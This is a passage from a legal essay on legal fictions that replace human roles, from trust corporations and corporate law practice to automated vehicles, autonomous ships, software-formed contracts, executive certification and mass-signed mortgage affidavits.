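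Liability rules added a higher standard of skill. Under *Part I The Duty of Care* of the Trustee Act 2000, courts hold professional trustees to the knowledge reasonably expected of someone in that business. A judge had already done this in *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co Ltd* (1980). Stanley and Lowe, two barristers, recount that Barclays' trust company held 99 percent of the shares in a family company. The family company lost heavily on speculative property development, and the court held the trustee liable for failing to step in. A cousin serving as second trustee would probably have faced a lower standard and had less money to pay damages. But the cousin would have been independent, whereas a colleague who countersigns a cheque works for the same employer as the person who wrote it.

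The requirement for two humans sometimes became a formality too. When one of a couple who owned a home together died, the survivor often became the sole owner, leaving no other beneficiary to protect. But the buyer could not tell this from the deeds. According to HM Land Registry, survivors had to prove their ownership or appoint a second trustee just to sign the receipt. An Act of 1964 solved this with a deeming clause, which treats the survivor as sole owner, for the buyer's benefit, if the sale document states this. The clause does not apply if the earlier deed bears a note that the couple had split their shares, or if a bankruptcy petition or order is registered against either of them. In those cases someone else might have a claim to the money, so a second trustee would serve a purpose.

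### The company that could not practise law

Trust companies had persuaded legislators that a corporation could do a trustee's job. A New York company tried to do a lawyer's job without any special legislation. It registered in 1901 under a statute that let people form a corporation for "any lawful business". Its directors chose the lawyers who advised and represented its subscribers, and controlled general policy and fees. In 1909 the legislature made it a crime for most corporations to practise law. The company won a court's approval to continue, but the head of a local bar association's grievance committee persuaded the court to reverse itself. The company appealed, and the New York Court of Appeals ruled against it in *Matter of Co-Operative Law Co* (1910).

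The court's first reason was that a company could not meet the conditions for becoming a lawyer. An applicant had to study, show good character, pass an examination and swear an oath, and then became subject to the court's discipline. The company answered that it employed people who had done all this. The judges called that an evasion because a company may not do indirectly what it may not do directly.

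The court's better argument was about loyalty. A lawyer on the company's payroll would take instructions from its directors, who might all be laymen, rather than from the client. The company would control the lawsuit and keep the fee. The court thought the lawyer would not owe the client "even the duty of counsel." It added that the public would have no remedy through disbarment. That seems overstated, because the court could still disbar the company's lawyers, though not the directors who gave them orders.

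The judges also refused to read "any lawful business" as including law. They required "specific language clearly indicating the intention" before companies could enter the learned professions. The US Supreme Court later took a similar approach to the word "person" in *Rowland*. The judges did not object to companies doing legal work as such, and title insurers could go on searching property records because anyone was allowed to.

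The opinion seems strongly influenced by professional self-interest. According to the opinion, a money-making employer would degrade the bar, but lawyers in private practice also had an interest in money. Robert H. Jackson, a New York lawyer who later joined the US Supreme Court, was more candid in an essay that the Robert H. Jackson Center posted as *Functions of the Trust Company in the Field of Law* (2025). He admitted that the public trusted bankers more than lawyers, and that bankers were more uniformly faithful, though to a less demanding ideal. He still thought the office of a lawyer was "too delicate, personal and confidential" for a corporation.

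The refusal has since softened through the kind of specific language the court wanted. New York law, as published by the State Senate, still generally bars corporations from providing services reserved for lawyers. But since 1970, lawyers there have been able to form professional corporations. Only lawyers may own the shares, and each remains personally liable for negligence in their own work and in work they directly supervise. Arizona went further in 2021 and began licensing law firms with owners who aren't lawyers, provided each firm has a lawyer responsible for compliance.

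### Bentham's attack and Fuller's defence

Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher and law reformer, heard Blackstone lecture at Oxford and spent much of his life attacking what Blackstone admired. He called a legal fiction a "wilful falsehood" that judges used to steal the power to make law, and wrote that fiction was as useful to justice as swindling is to trade. He argued that the legislature should openly repeal bad rules and that judges had no business evading good ones. He also suspected a financial motive, because lawyers and court officials collected fees for steps that served no other purpose.

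The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered this kind of criticism in articles from 1930 and 1931, later published as the book *Legal Fictions*. He argued that a fiction is not a lie because it is not meant to deceive. For example, some courts held landowners liable to children who trespassed and were hurt by dangerous machinery, on the ground that the machinery had "invited" them in. Nobody believed in the invitation, but it let judges reach a result that seemed right before they could state a new principle to support it. Fuller saw a danger in fictions that people start to believe. He also drew on the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger, who thought that a useful fiction has to be removed before the final answer, like a number that a mathematician adds to simplify a calculation and later subtracts.

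Fuller is right that Doe, Roe and the crier fooled no one in the courtroom, but that didn't help the people whom real sureties and guarantors had protected. An heir who knew the crier had no land was as badly off as one who believed in him. Vaihinger's condition explains the harm better than deception does. The imaginary search in Oxfordshire drops out because the defendant ends up in the same court either way, but the crier's guarantee does not, because the heirs' loss was real and the land meant to compensate them never existed.

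Bentham's account fits the common recovery well. Courts defeated a statute that Parliament had not repealed, and landowners paid for an elaborate ceremony to achieve what a single deed could have done. The 1833 Act is close to what he wanted. But it also partly supports Fuller, because Parliament kept the result that the fiction had produced. If judges had waited for legislation, landowners would have been bound by their entails for another three and a half centuries. Bentham would have found less to attack in trust corporations, which Parliament authorised in plain words. In the New York case, he might have approved of the judges, who left the change to the legislature, but not of the lawyers, who guarded their monopoly.

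### Why some substitutes lasted

How long a fiction lasted is a poor guide to whether it worked. The common recovery survived for over 350 years because it suited the people who used it, and the people it harmed had little say. It ended when a cheaper way to get the same result replaced it.

The trust corporation has lasted for a better reason, which is that it still protects beneficiaries, though in a different way. A second trustee was there to prevent theft. A company trustee has capital that beneficiaries can claim against, and a court will hold it to a professional standard, so the protection relies more on paying for losses than on stopping them. The crier could offer neither kind of protection. The New York company might have been able to pay damages, but the court thought a client needed someone who would take the client's side against anyone, including an employer, and the company's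 structure made that doubtful. When legislators and courts later admitted corporate law firms, they attached conditions aimed at this problem.

A company that deploys an AI prescriber could quite easily follow the trust corporation's example by holding capital to pay injured patients. It would have more trouble replacing a doctor who refuses an instruction because it would hurt the patient, and a capital requirement would not help with that.

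## Automated driving systems as drivers

Besides driving, a driver must pull over for the police, make way for fire engines and stay to help after a crash. Legislators who wanted driverless cars dealt with the driving first and have had to address several of the other duties later, often after a car caused trouble on the street.

### How a treaty came to accept cars without drivers

The Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 and the Vienna Convention of 1968 both require every vehicle on the move to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. Smith (2020), in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, counted 133 countries bound by at least one of these treaties and 47 bound by both. Once automated cars were in development, governments read the requirement in three ways:

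1. Only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, so at least some automated cars have none and break the rule.
2. A human who merely sets the destination or tells the car to stop is also a driver, so every automated car can have one.
3. The treaties did not contemplate automated driving, so the requirement does not apply to it.

The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "driver" best. A passenger who types in an address has some control over the trip, but could rarely react in time to avoid hitting a cyclist. The argument that the requirement doesn't apply at all is too broad. Hardly any old laws were written with AI in mind, so the same reasoning would remove most human role requirements.

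Governments that favoured the narrow reading wanted to amend the Vienna Convention. But the Geneva Convention has similar wording, and nobody has managed to amend it, because two-thirds of its parties would have to accept the change. If the Vienna Convention needed an amendment to allow driverless cars, the Geneva Convention presumably still prohibited them. A country bound by both might have had to argue that the same car had a driver under one treaty but not the other.

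The compromise was Article 34bis, which has been in force since July 2022. UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), a document of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, sets out the text with an explanation. The article has four parts:

- **The fiction.** The requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied".
- **The period.** The fiction lasts only while the vehicle is using an automated driving system. Such a system must handle steering, speed, monitoring of the road, responses to traffic and the planning of manoeuvres on a sustained basis. Features that only assist a human driver do not qualify.
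- **The conditions.** The system must comply with technical rules for vehicles and with "domestic legislation governing operation".
- **The territory.** The fiction applies only in the country whose rules the system meets, so a car approved in Germany gains no right to drive itself in France.

The fiction covers only that one requirement. The Vienna Convention also requires a driver involved in a crash to stop, to identify themselves on request and to notify the police if someone is hurt. Article 34bis does not assign those duties to anyone. The UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* explains that each country can make its own rules to ensure that someone still fulfils a driver's usual duties. The treaty allows such rules but does not require them, so a country can permit driverless cars without assigning these duties to anyone, even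 when a pedestrian is injured.

The word "moving" also limits the driver requirement. The requirement arguably doesn't cover a robotaxi that has stalled across a junction, even though that is when a fire crew most needs the vehicle to have a driver.

Read literally, Article 34bis would stop applying when a system runs a red light, because the system is not then complying with the law on operation. The car would also be breaking the rule that it must have a driver. A court following the approach in *Fowler* would probably avoid this result, because the article's conditions are there to let countries decide which systems may operate and how.

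Smith argues that the drafters left the article ambiguous on purpose. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's definition in *Verrette*, the word "deemed" implies that the car has no driver, which is what supporters of the narrow reading believed. The British government believed that both treaties already allowed automated cars, and it called the amendment "merely clarificatory". Both sides could therefore accept the wording without giving up their positions. The procedure also relied on a fiction, since the Vienna Convention deems its parties to have accepted an amendment unless a third of them reject it or call for a conference within a year.

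### Texas rewrites its clause

The United States is a party only to the Geneva Convention, so Article 34bis does not bind it. American states write their own traffic laws, and Texas has used two different legal fictions. FindLaw's *Texas Transportation Code* (2024) reproduces the first, enacted in 2017 as section 545.453. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) rewrote it and moved it to section 545.454.

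| Question | 2017 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the car when the system is engaged? | The system's owner, "solely" for judging compliance with traffic law | The system itself, for purposes "including" compliance with traffic law |
| Who receives a ticket? | The system's owner, as operator | The vehicle's owner, or the company that holds the state's authorisation |
| Who needs a driving licence? | No human does, and the system is considered licensed | No one does |

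The 2017 text was an attribution clause, and the word "solely" limited its legal fiction to traffic law. The 2025 text names the machine as operator and replaces that limit with the word "including". Suppose a robotaxi injures a cyclist, who sues the company for careless driving. Under the old text, the company's status as operator had no bearing on the claim. Under the new one, the company could argue that the legislature has made the system the operator instead of the company. The argument should fail, because a system has no money and the legislature gave no sign that it wanted to leave injured people with nobody to sue.

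The change to the licence rule is an improvement because an exemption avoids a problem that the old fiction created. A licence can expire, and a court can suspend it, so a judge who followed the fiction to its inevitable consequences would have had to decide how software renews a licence.

The ticket rule has a less obvious effect when a manufacturer sells a car but keeps ownership of the software that drives it. The 2017 text seemed to make the manufacturer responsible in that case, although it took its definition of "owner" from a vehicle registration law and may have referred to the car's owner. The 2025 text clearly makes the car's owner responsible, so the owner could receive a speeding ticket for a decision that only the manufacturer could have changed.

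The new law also appears to leave no one to ticket for violations by Level 3 systems, which need a human to take over when prompted. Level 4 and 5 systems can bring the car to a safe stop on their own. The 2017 law covered only systems that could handle their own failures. The 2025 law makes a Level 3 system the operator as well, but its ticket rule covers only vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5. So if a Level 3 system speeds, the human in the driver's seat is not the operator, and section 545.454 assigns the ticket to no one. The gap looks accidental, and a duty table would have exposed it, though a court could perhaps hold that the human is still a driver under some other provision.

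Since 28 May 2026, companies that carry passengers or goods in Texas without a human driver have needed state authorisation. According to *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a page from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, the authorisation is free and does not expire. Applicants vouch for their own vehicles, and the department must approve any application that meets the requirements. It can suspend or restrict an authorisation if a vehicle endangers the public, but says it is unlikely to act unless serious bodily injury is involved. A company whose cars often block traffic but seldom hurt anyone may therefore face little risk of suspension or restriction.

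For ride-hailing companies, however, the same Act says that a "driver" includes the automated vehicle, rather than the system inside it. The Act excludes any rule that "by its nature reasonably applies only to a human driver", and it makes the same exception for commercial trucks. Limits on working hours are an easy case because software doesn't get tired. A duty to check that the cargo is secure is harder, because a human driver normally does the check but loose cargo is just as dangerous when the truck drives itself. The exception depends on whether a rule fits only a human, but it is more useful to ask whether anyone still needs the protection that the rule gave.

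### Acts performed "electronically"

Michigan's vehicle code, as reproduced in Justia's *2020 Michigan Compiled Laws* (2020), treats an engaged automated driving system as the driver for judging compliance with traffic law. It also deems the system "to satisfy electronically all physical acts" that the law requires of a driver. The current version, in the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 257.665*, has nearly the same wording.

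For steering, braking and signalling, this clause involves almost no fiction. The system does control the brakes, and the clause only prevents the objection that the law expected a foot on a pedal. But a driver also has to perform physical acts outside the car, such as helping an injured pedestrian. If the clause covers "all" physical acts, the system would legally have helped the pedestrian even if it did nothing. The word "electronically" supports a narrower reading, under which the clause covers only acts a system can perform by electronic means, such as calling an ambulance, but not moving someone out of the path of traffic. The narrower reading is better because the broad one would abolish the pedestrian's protection through a phrase about how a car works its brakes.

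Michigan's clause is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the code. Miller Canfield's *Michigan’s New Automated Vehicle Legislation*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the code defines a driver as a "person" who drives or physically controls a vehicle, and a "person" as a human or an organisation. A court should prefer the specific clause to the general definition, as the majority in *Rowland* observed. The firm compares the clause with a letter to Google in which the federal road safety agency accepted that a system could be the "driver" under certain vehicle safety standards. Those standards concern equipment, so the agency did not have to consider what a driver does after a crash.

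For fleets that manufacturers run themselves, Michigan's *MCL 257.665b* goes further and also treats "any remote or expert-controlled assist activity" as the driver. A person who guides a stuck car from an office might seem to be its driver, but the law gives that status to the activity instead. This could spare employees from being held responsible for a car they see only on a screen. The law also protects the public by requiring the manufacturer to insure the fleet and assume liability whenever the system is at fault.

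Florida law once treated the person who switched on the automated driving technology as the vehicle's operator (Florida Senate, *2016 Florida Statutes*, 2016), but by 2023 it treated the system itself as the operator (Florida Senate, *2023 Florida Statutes*, 2023). The older rule kept a human responsible, but it would have made a passenger who pressed a start button answerable for everything the car did next.

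### Who bears the driver's duties now

The table compares Texas and California, which use different techniques. California has not made the machine a driver. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. The state gives the manufacturer separate duties.

| Driver's duty | Texas | California | Outcome |
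|---|---|---|---|
| Obey traffic rules | The vehicle's owner or authorisation holder gets the ticket | The manufacturer gets a notice | Moved |
| Answer the police | The company must have a support specialist available | A remote human must answer within 30 seconds | Moved |
| Make way for emergency crews | The company must explain how to remove the vehicle | The manufacturer must clear its fleet from an emergency area and, from July 2028, send a technician | Moved |
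| Help after a crash | The vehicle, someone acting for it or a human driver | The manufacturer must send a technician, from July 2028 | Unsettled |
| Set out warning devices behind a stopped truck | The driver, under a federal rule | The driver, under the same rule | Kept, but nobody is there to do it |

#### Traffic rules

Until July 2026, a California police officer who saw an empty car make an illegal turn had no driver to ticket. AB 1777 lets the officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, unless the DMV sets a different deadline. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as shifting responsibility from nonexistent drivers to manufacturers.

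The notice is weaker than a ticket. The Act attaches no fine to it, and it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. Land Line, a magazine for truckers, reports that critics complain the Act does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) provides part of the answer, explaining that the department can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars operate. Such limits could deter companies more than the ticket in Texas, since a fine meant for one careless human matters little to a company running a fleet. But unlike a ticket, which follows from the violation, the limits depend on the DMV's willingness to act.

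#### Police and emergency crews

Emergency workers have had to deal with stalled cars that have no driver to move them. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, describes a car that became stranded near a grass fire close to Redwood City in August 2025. Nobody could redirect it, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get in and move it. That December, a power cut in San Francisco reportedly stalled around 1,500 robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Emergency workers who tried to reach the companies faced delays of up to 53 minutes. Outside California, a police officer in Nashville also had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic.

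A human driver would have moved in seconds after a shout or a wave. AB 1777 breaks that simple exchange into several duties for the manufacturer, most of which took effect in July 2026:

- A remote human operator must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds.
- That person must be able to immobilise the car, move it as directed or let an emergency worker move it.
- Each car must carry a two-way voice link to a remote human, who must also respond within 30 seconds.
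- Within two minutes of an official message declaring an emergency area, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

Heavy trucks need the telephone line but not the voice link. A larger doubt is whether companies could meet a 30-second rule for answering calls during another power cut. A company can easily answer one call that quickly, but 1,500 cars that stall together may produce hundreds of calls at once. Human-driven cars do not have this problem, because each has its own driver.

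California's SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, addresses that weakness. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), manufacturers will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once. They must warn local authorities when a whole fleet fails, and immediately send a "local incident technician" after a crash or when emergency workers ask for one. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, notes that companies previously had no duty to help at the scene. Anyone who drives a car remotely must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.

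Six years after robotaxi companies began removing people from cars, California decided to require a technician to come to the vehicle when officials request one. This new human role requirement restores physical presence, one of the things a driver provided by default, but more slowly, because the technician has to travel to the car. The law does not take effect until July 2028, and the DMV has until then to set guidelines on reasonable response times. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), reports fines of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician, which is a long delay during a fire. Other violations carry fines of up to $5,000.

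#### Help after a crash

Texas requires the vehicle, someone acting "on behalf of the automated motor vehicle" or a human driver to follow the state's rules on crashes. These include stopping, giving information and providing reasonable help to the injured. Because the law lists the three as alternatives, the duty still exists but no particular person has to perform it. A human driver who leaves the scene of a fatal crash in Texas commits a felony. If a driverless truck did the same, prosecutors could not punish the vehicle, and there might not have been anyone acting on its behalf whom they could charge.

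Florida removed the duty more openly. According to a Florida Senate summary, the bill exempts driverless vehicles from the duty to give information and render aid if the owner promptly reports the crash to the police or the vehicle can alert them itself. This keeps the most useful part of a driver's help, which is calling for help, because an ambulance crew can do more than most motorists. There is also no driver who might flee because they are drunk or frightened.

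But somebody still has to see what has happened after a collision. In October 2023 another car knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions. A human driver might also have failed to see her at first, but would have had a reason to get out and look.

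Recorded data replaces some of what a driver could tell investigators. California requires the car to save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. The data is more reliable than a shaken driver's memory of the impact, but the Cruise case shows that the seconds after a collision can matter as much as those before it.

#### Warning devices behind a stopped truck

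When a commercial truck stops on a road or its shoulder, a federal rule requires the driver to set out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, within ten minutes. On an ordinary two-way road, one goes about 10 feet from the truck, one about 100 feet ahead of it, and one about 100 feet behind. A truck cannot place these devices itself, so Waymo and another developer, Aurora, asked in 2023 for permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

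The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused the request in December 2024 because the companies had not shown that the beacons would be at least as safe. Aurora challenged the refusal in court. In October 2025 the agency granted Aurora a waiver, which federal law limits to three months at a time, and left the rule unchanged.

The dispute is useful because both sides had to discuss what the triangles are for. A beacon begins flashing at once, without a person having to walk along a motorway at night. But triangles warn drivers before they reach the truck, and a light on the cab may be hard to see from behind a trailer or around a bend. Evidence can settle which method prevents more collisions. Under a clause like Michigan's, no one would have to answer that question, because the law would deem the physical act performed. Texas's exception for rules that apply only to human drivers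 might have the same effect, but a state cannot exempt trucks in interstate trade from a federal rule.

### Companies with a name and a master on shore

The law can name a company as the driver instead of the machine. Smith thinks this would describe the technology more accurately, since companies continue to supervise and update their systems after the cars are on the road. An American model law from 2019 takes this approach. The University of Alabama's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2022) explains that an "automated-driving provider" that designates a vehicle as its own becomes the legal driver. Rules for drivers then apply to an organisation that can pay fines and hire people to answer calls.

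Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's role instead of deeming anyone to be the driver. Before a car can legally drive itself, an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take general responsibility for how it drives. That company must be of good repute and in good financial standing, a requirement similar to the capital test for trust corporations. If a person in the car can take control, the Act calls them the "user-in-charge". They are immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but still have duties such as insuring it. If nobody in the car has that role, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

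A company would therefore be responsible for a stalled robotaxi in London from the start, whereas California needed two further Acts to reach a similar position. Under the British scheme, giving regulators false safety information is also a crime for which senior managers can be liable, which discourages companies from hiding what they know. However, Parliament left much of the operator's job to later regulations. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so it has not yet been tested by an event like San Francisco's power cut.

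In 2023, the working group on autonomous ships at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping body, agreed that every such ship should have a human master, however automated it is. The master need not be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary. The IMO has been developing a code for autonomous cargo ships, with a voluntary version due in May 2026 and a mandatory one planned for 2032.

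This avoids most of the problems that arise on the roads, because every rule that refers to "the master" still refers to a person. The condition about intervening also gives the master some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, but only if the master has enough time and information to intervene. Rescue is the hardest duty to perform from land. The law of the sea requires a master to help people in danger when this would not seriously endanger the ship. A master on shore can turn an empty ship towards a capsized boat and alert the coastguard, but has no crew on board to pull anyone out of the water.

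## Software as signatory

Most of the duties that driverless vehicles left behind were physical. Signing a document takes almost no physical effort, and machines were producing signatures long before they could drive. But a signature has several functions:

- It identifies the person behind a document.
- It shows that the person agrees to it.
- It makes people pause before they commit themselves. Lon Fuller, the defender of legal fictions, wrote in 1941 that formalities guard against acting on impulse.
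- It exposes the signer to liability if a signed statement is false.

Software can serve the first function very well, because a cryptographic signature is harder to forge than handwriting. A person can also agree in advance to whatever a program will later do. But if no human sees a document, no one stops to consider it before it is signed, and liability for a false statement usually depends on what a human knew.

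### Contracts that no human reads

In the United States, the main rules on contracts made by software come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. In an example from the official comments, a carmaker's computer orders parts when its data meet preset conditions, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges delivery.

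Section 14 prevents either company from escaping the contract by arguing that no human intended it. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. That is close to the truth for the carmaker, which wants parts whenever stock runs low, even if nobody there knows about this morning's order. It is more of a fiction when a company tells an AI system to find good deals and the system buys something nobody had considered. The drafters foresaw in 1999 that software might learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, and they left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if that happened.

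Section 9 of the Act attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the comments explain that this includes acts of the person's electronic agent. An electronic signature must also come from a person who intends to sign. Software therefore never signs for itself under the Act, and the signature that the carmaker's computer produces is the carmaker's.

The term "electronic agent" is therefore misleading. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as instruments of their users, which cannot be legal agents. A company can sometimes disown a contract by showing that the employee who made it had no authority to do so, but it cannot use this defence when a program made the contract, because a tool has no legal authority to exceed. Powell argues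 that the *Restatement* was written with simple programs in mind and that the law of agency should recognise autonomous systems as persons. Companies could then try to escape unwelcome contracts by claiming that the system exceeded its authority, which is the kind of blame-shifting that Baeyaert feared.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, has similar definitions. It stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law, not E-SIGN, determines who that person is. E-SIGN changes requirements for writing, signatures or paper but leaves other legal duties unchanged, so a lender must still give a required warning but can send it electronically.

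The UN's trade law commission adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide the next year (UNCITRAL, 2025). It deals with a newer situation, in which companies often use systems that someone else designed and operates. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. Otherwise the law attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The text avoids calling the system's output a "decision" because the word might imply that the system had a will of its own. Like any model law, it binds nobody until a country enacts it.

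These rules make contracts easier to form, but they remove the pause that signing used to provide. The American model Act restores a little of it. If a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 and the seller's website offers no chance to correct the error, the shopper can cancel by promptly telling the seller and returning the goods, provided they have not benefited from them. Sellers can avoid this risk by adding a confirmation screen. Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) gives wider protection. Anyone who deals with an electronic agent is bound only if a person representing them could have reviewed the terms beforehand. That would be a problem for the carmaker and its supplier, whose computers trade quickly because nobody reviews the terms.

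### Whose mind counts when two programs trade

Attribution settles who is bound, but some contract rules also depend on what a party knew. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew this. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and acted unconscionably. When two programs make a contract, both sides might be unaware of the contract until later.

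In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply these rules to 13 trades between programs on a cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine ran the exchange and B2C2 traded on it. The trades resulted from a chain of events in April 2017:

1. Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's routine offers. The supply of offers gradually dried up.
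2. B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from other traders' offers. When it found too few, it used a fallback price that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set at 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.
3. The exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

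B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, around 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described filled orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that the trades were void or voidable because the customers had made a mistake.

Four of the five judges rejected this argument. They refused to ask what the traders would have thought if they had met in person, because the traders had chosen to let programs deal for them. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so the majority examined the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They accepted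 the trial judge's finding that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. They also held that the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. In his view, the court should have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown, and Mance thought any trader would have reached the same conclusion. He would have reversed the trades, because nobody had suggested that doing so would harm B2C2 or anyone else. Although the size of B2C2's windfall makes this attractive, the majority's approach gives traders more certainty. A company that automates its trading can rely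 on its contracts without guessing how a judge will later view the price.

The majority's test also has a weakness: a programmer who thinks less about what might go wrong will know less, and so have less to answer for. The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik objected that a programmer cannot know about a future mistake. The majority replied that foreseeing the type of mistake is enough. That answer works for Boonen, who chose the price himself. If an AI agent built on a language model had offered the same price, perhaps no human would have chosen it, and the people who trained the model might work for another company and know nothing about the trade. The majority also considered what the person running the program learned before the contract was formed, so a deployer who noticed the fault and let the system continue could still lose the bargain, while one who noticed nothing would probably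 keep it.

The Model Law's drafters considered adding a rule on state of mind but left the question to judges. They did include an optional article, closer to Mance's view, that stops a party from relying on an automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that the other side did not expect it. This could have helped Quoine's customers, but the article gives way to any agreement between the parties, and B2C2 would have pointed to the term that made trades irreversible. Companies can also settle the matter in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers standard terms for automated contracting, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May version.

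### What a chief executive certifies

People can authorise software to make promises for them because they can decide in advance to accept the results. Certification is harder to delegate because the signer states that something is true and often describes what they personally know or have done. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* lets a notary or court clerk sign electronically, but under its comments the notary is still expected to be in the room with the signer and to check the signer's identity. Many states have since allowed notaries to do this by video, but a human still does the checking.

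Congress created one of the best-known certificates in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. Software could do much of the work behind the certificate:

| What the officer certifies | What software could do | What still depends on the officer |
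|---|---|---|
| The officer has reviewed the report | Read it and list inconsistencies | Reviewing it |
| To the officer's knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement | Compare it with the company's records | Knowing of nothing that makes it false, including facts that no record shows |
| To the officer's knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's finances | Recalculate the figures and flag unusual changes | Judging whether the overall picture is fair |
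| The officers are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them | Run and test the controls | Accepting responsibility and reaching a conclusion |
| The officers have told the auditors and audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving management | Collect known cases and send them | Reporting fraud that the officer learned about in conversation |

The officer's knowledge can be second-hand, and many large companies ask lower managers to sign similar statements for the people above them. An AI system could replace much of this chain and might do the checking better. But if it also signed the final certificate in the chief executive's name, the certificate would say "based on my knowledge" even though the chief executive might never have opened the report. Securities and Exchange Commission rules already forbid an officer to let another person sign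 the certificate under a power of attorney, although a company can authorise other people to sign its contracts.

An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act is wilful. Prosecutors must prove that the officer knew the report was false, which makes the threat weaker than it sounds. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried under the new law. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. An Alabama judge later held him responsible in a civil case and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

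AI could make it easier or harder to hold executives liable for what they certify. A system that warns the chief executive in writing about suspicious figures makes it harder for the executive to claim ignorance. But if a legislature deemed the system to be the certifying officer, the certificate would no longer expose any executive to liability. Treating the chief executive as knowing everything the system had read would restore that liability, but could send an executive to prison over a fact buried among millions of records.

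### Affidavits signed in bulk

Employees of American mortgage companies signed court documents without knowing whether they were accurate. In about half the states, a lender usually has to sue before it can take a borrower's home. It can often win without a trial by filing an affidavit, a sworn written statement in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge of the company's records how much the borrower owes. After house prices collapsed, lenders needed huge numbers of these affidavits.

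Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, admitted under questioning by borrowers' lawyers that he signed up to 10,000 affidavits and other documents a month. At that rate, he would have had about a minute for each if he did nothing else during working hours. He also admitted that he did not read them in full and that no notary watched him sign, although the documents stated otherwise. At DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, employees signed one another's names. Its former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty to a scheme that produced more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents, and received a five-year prison sentence.

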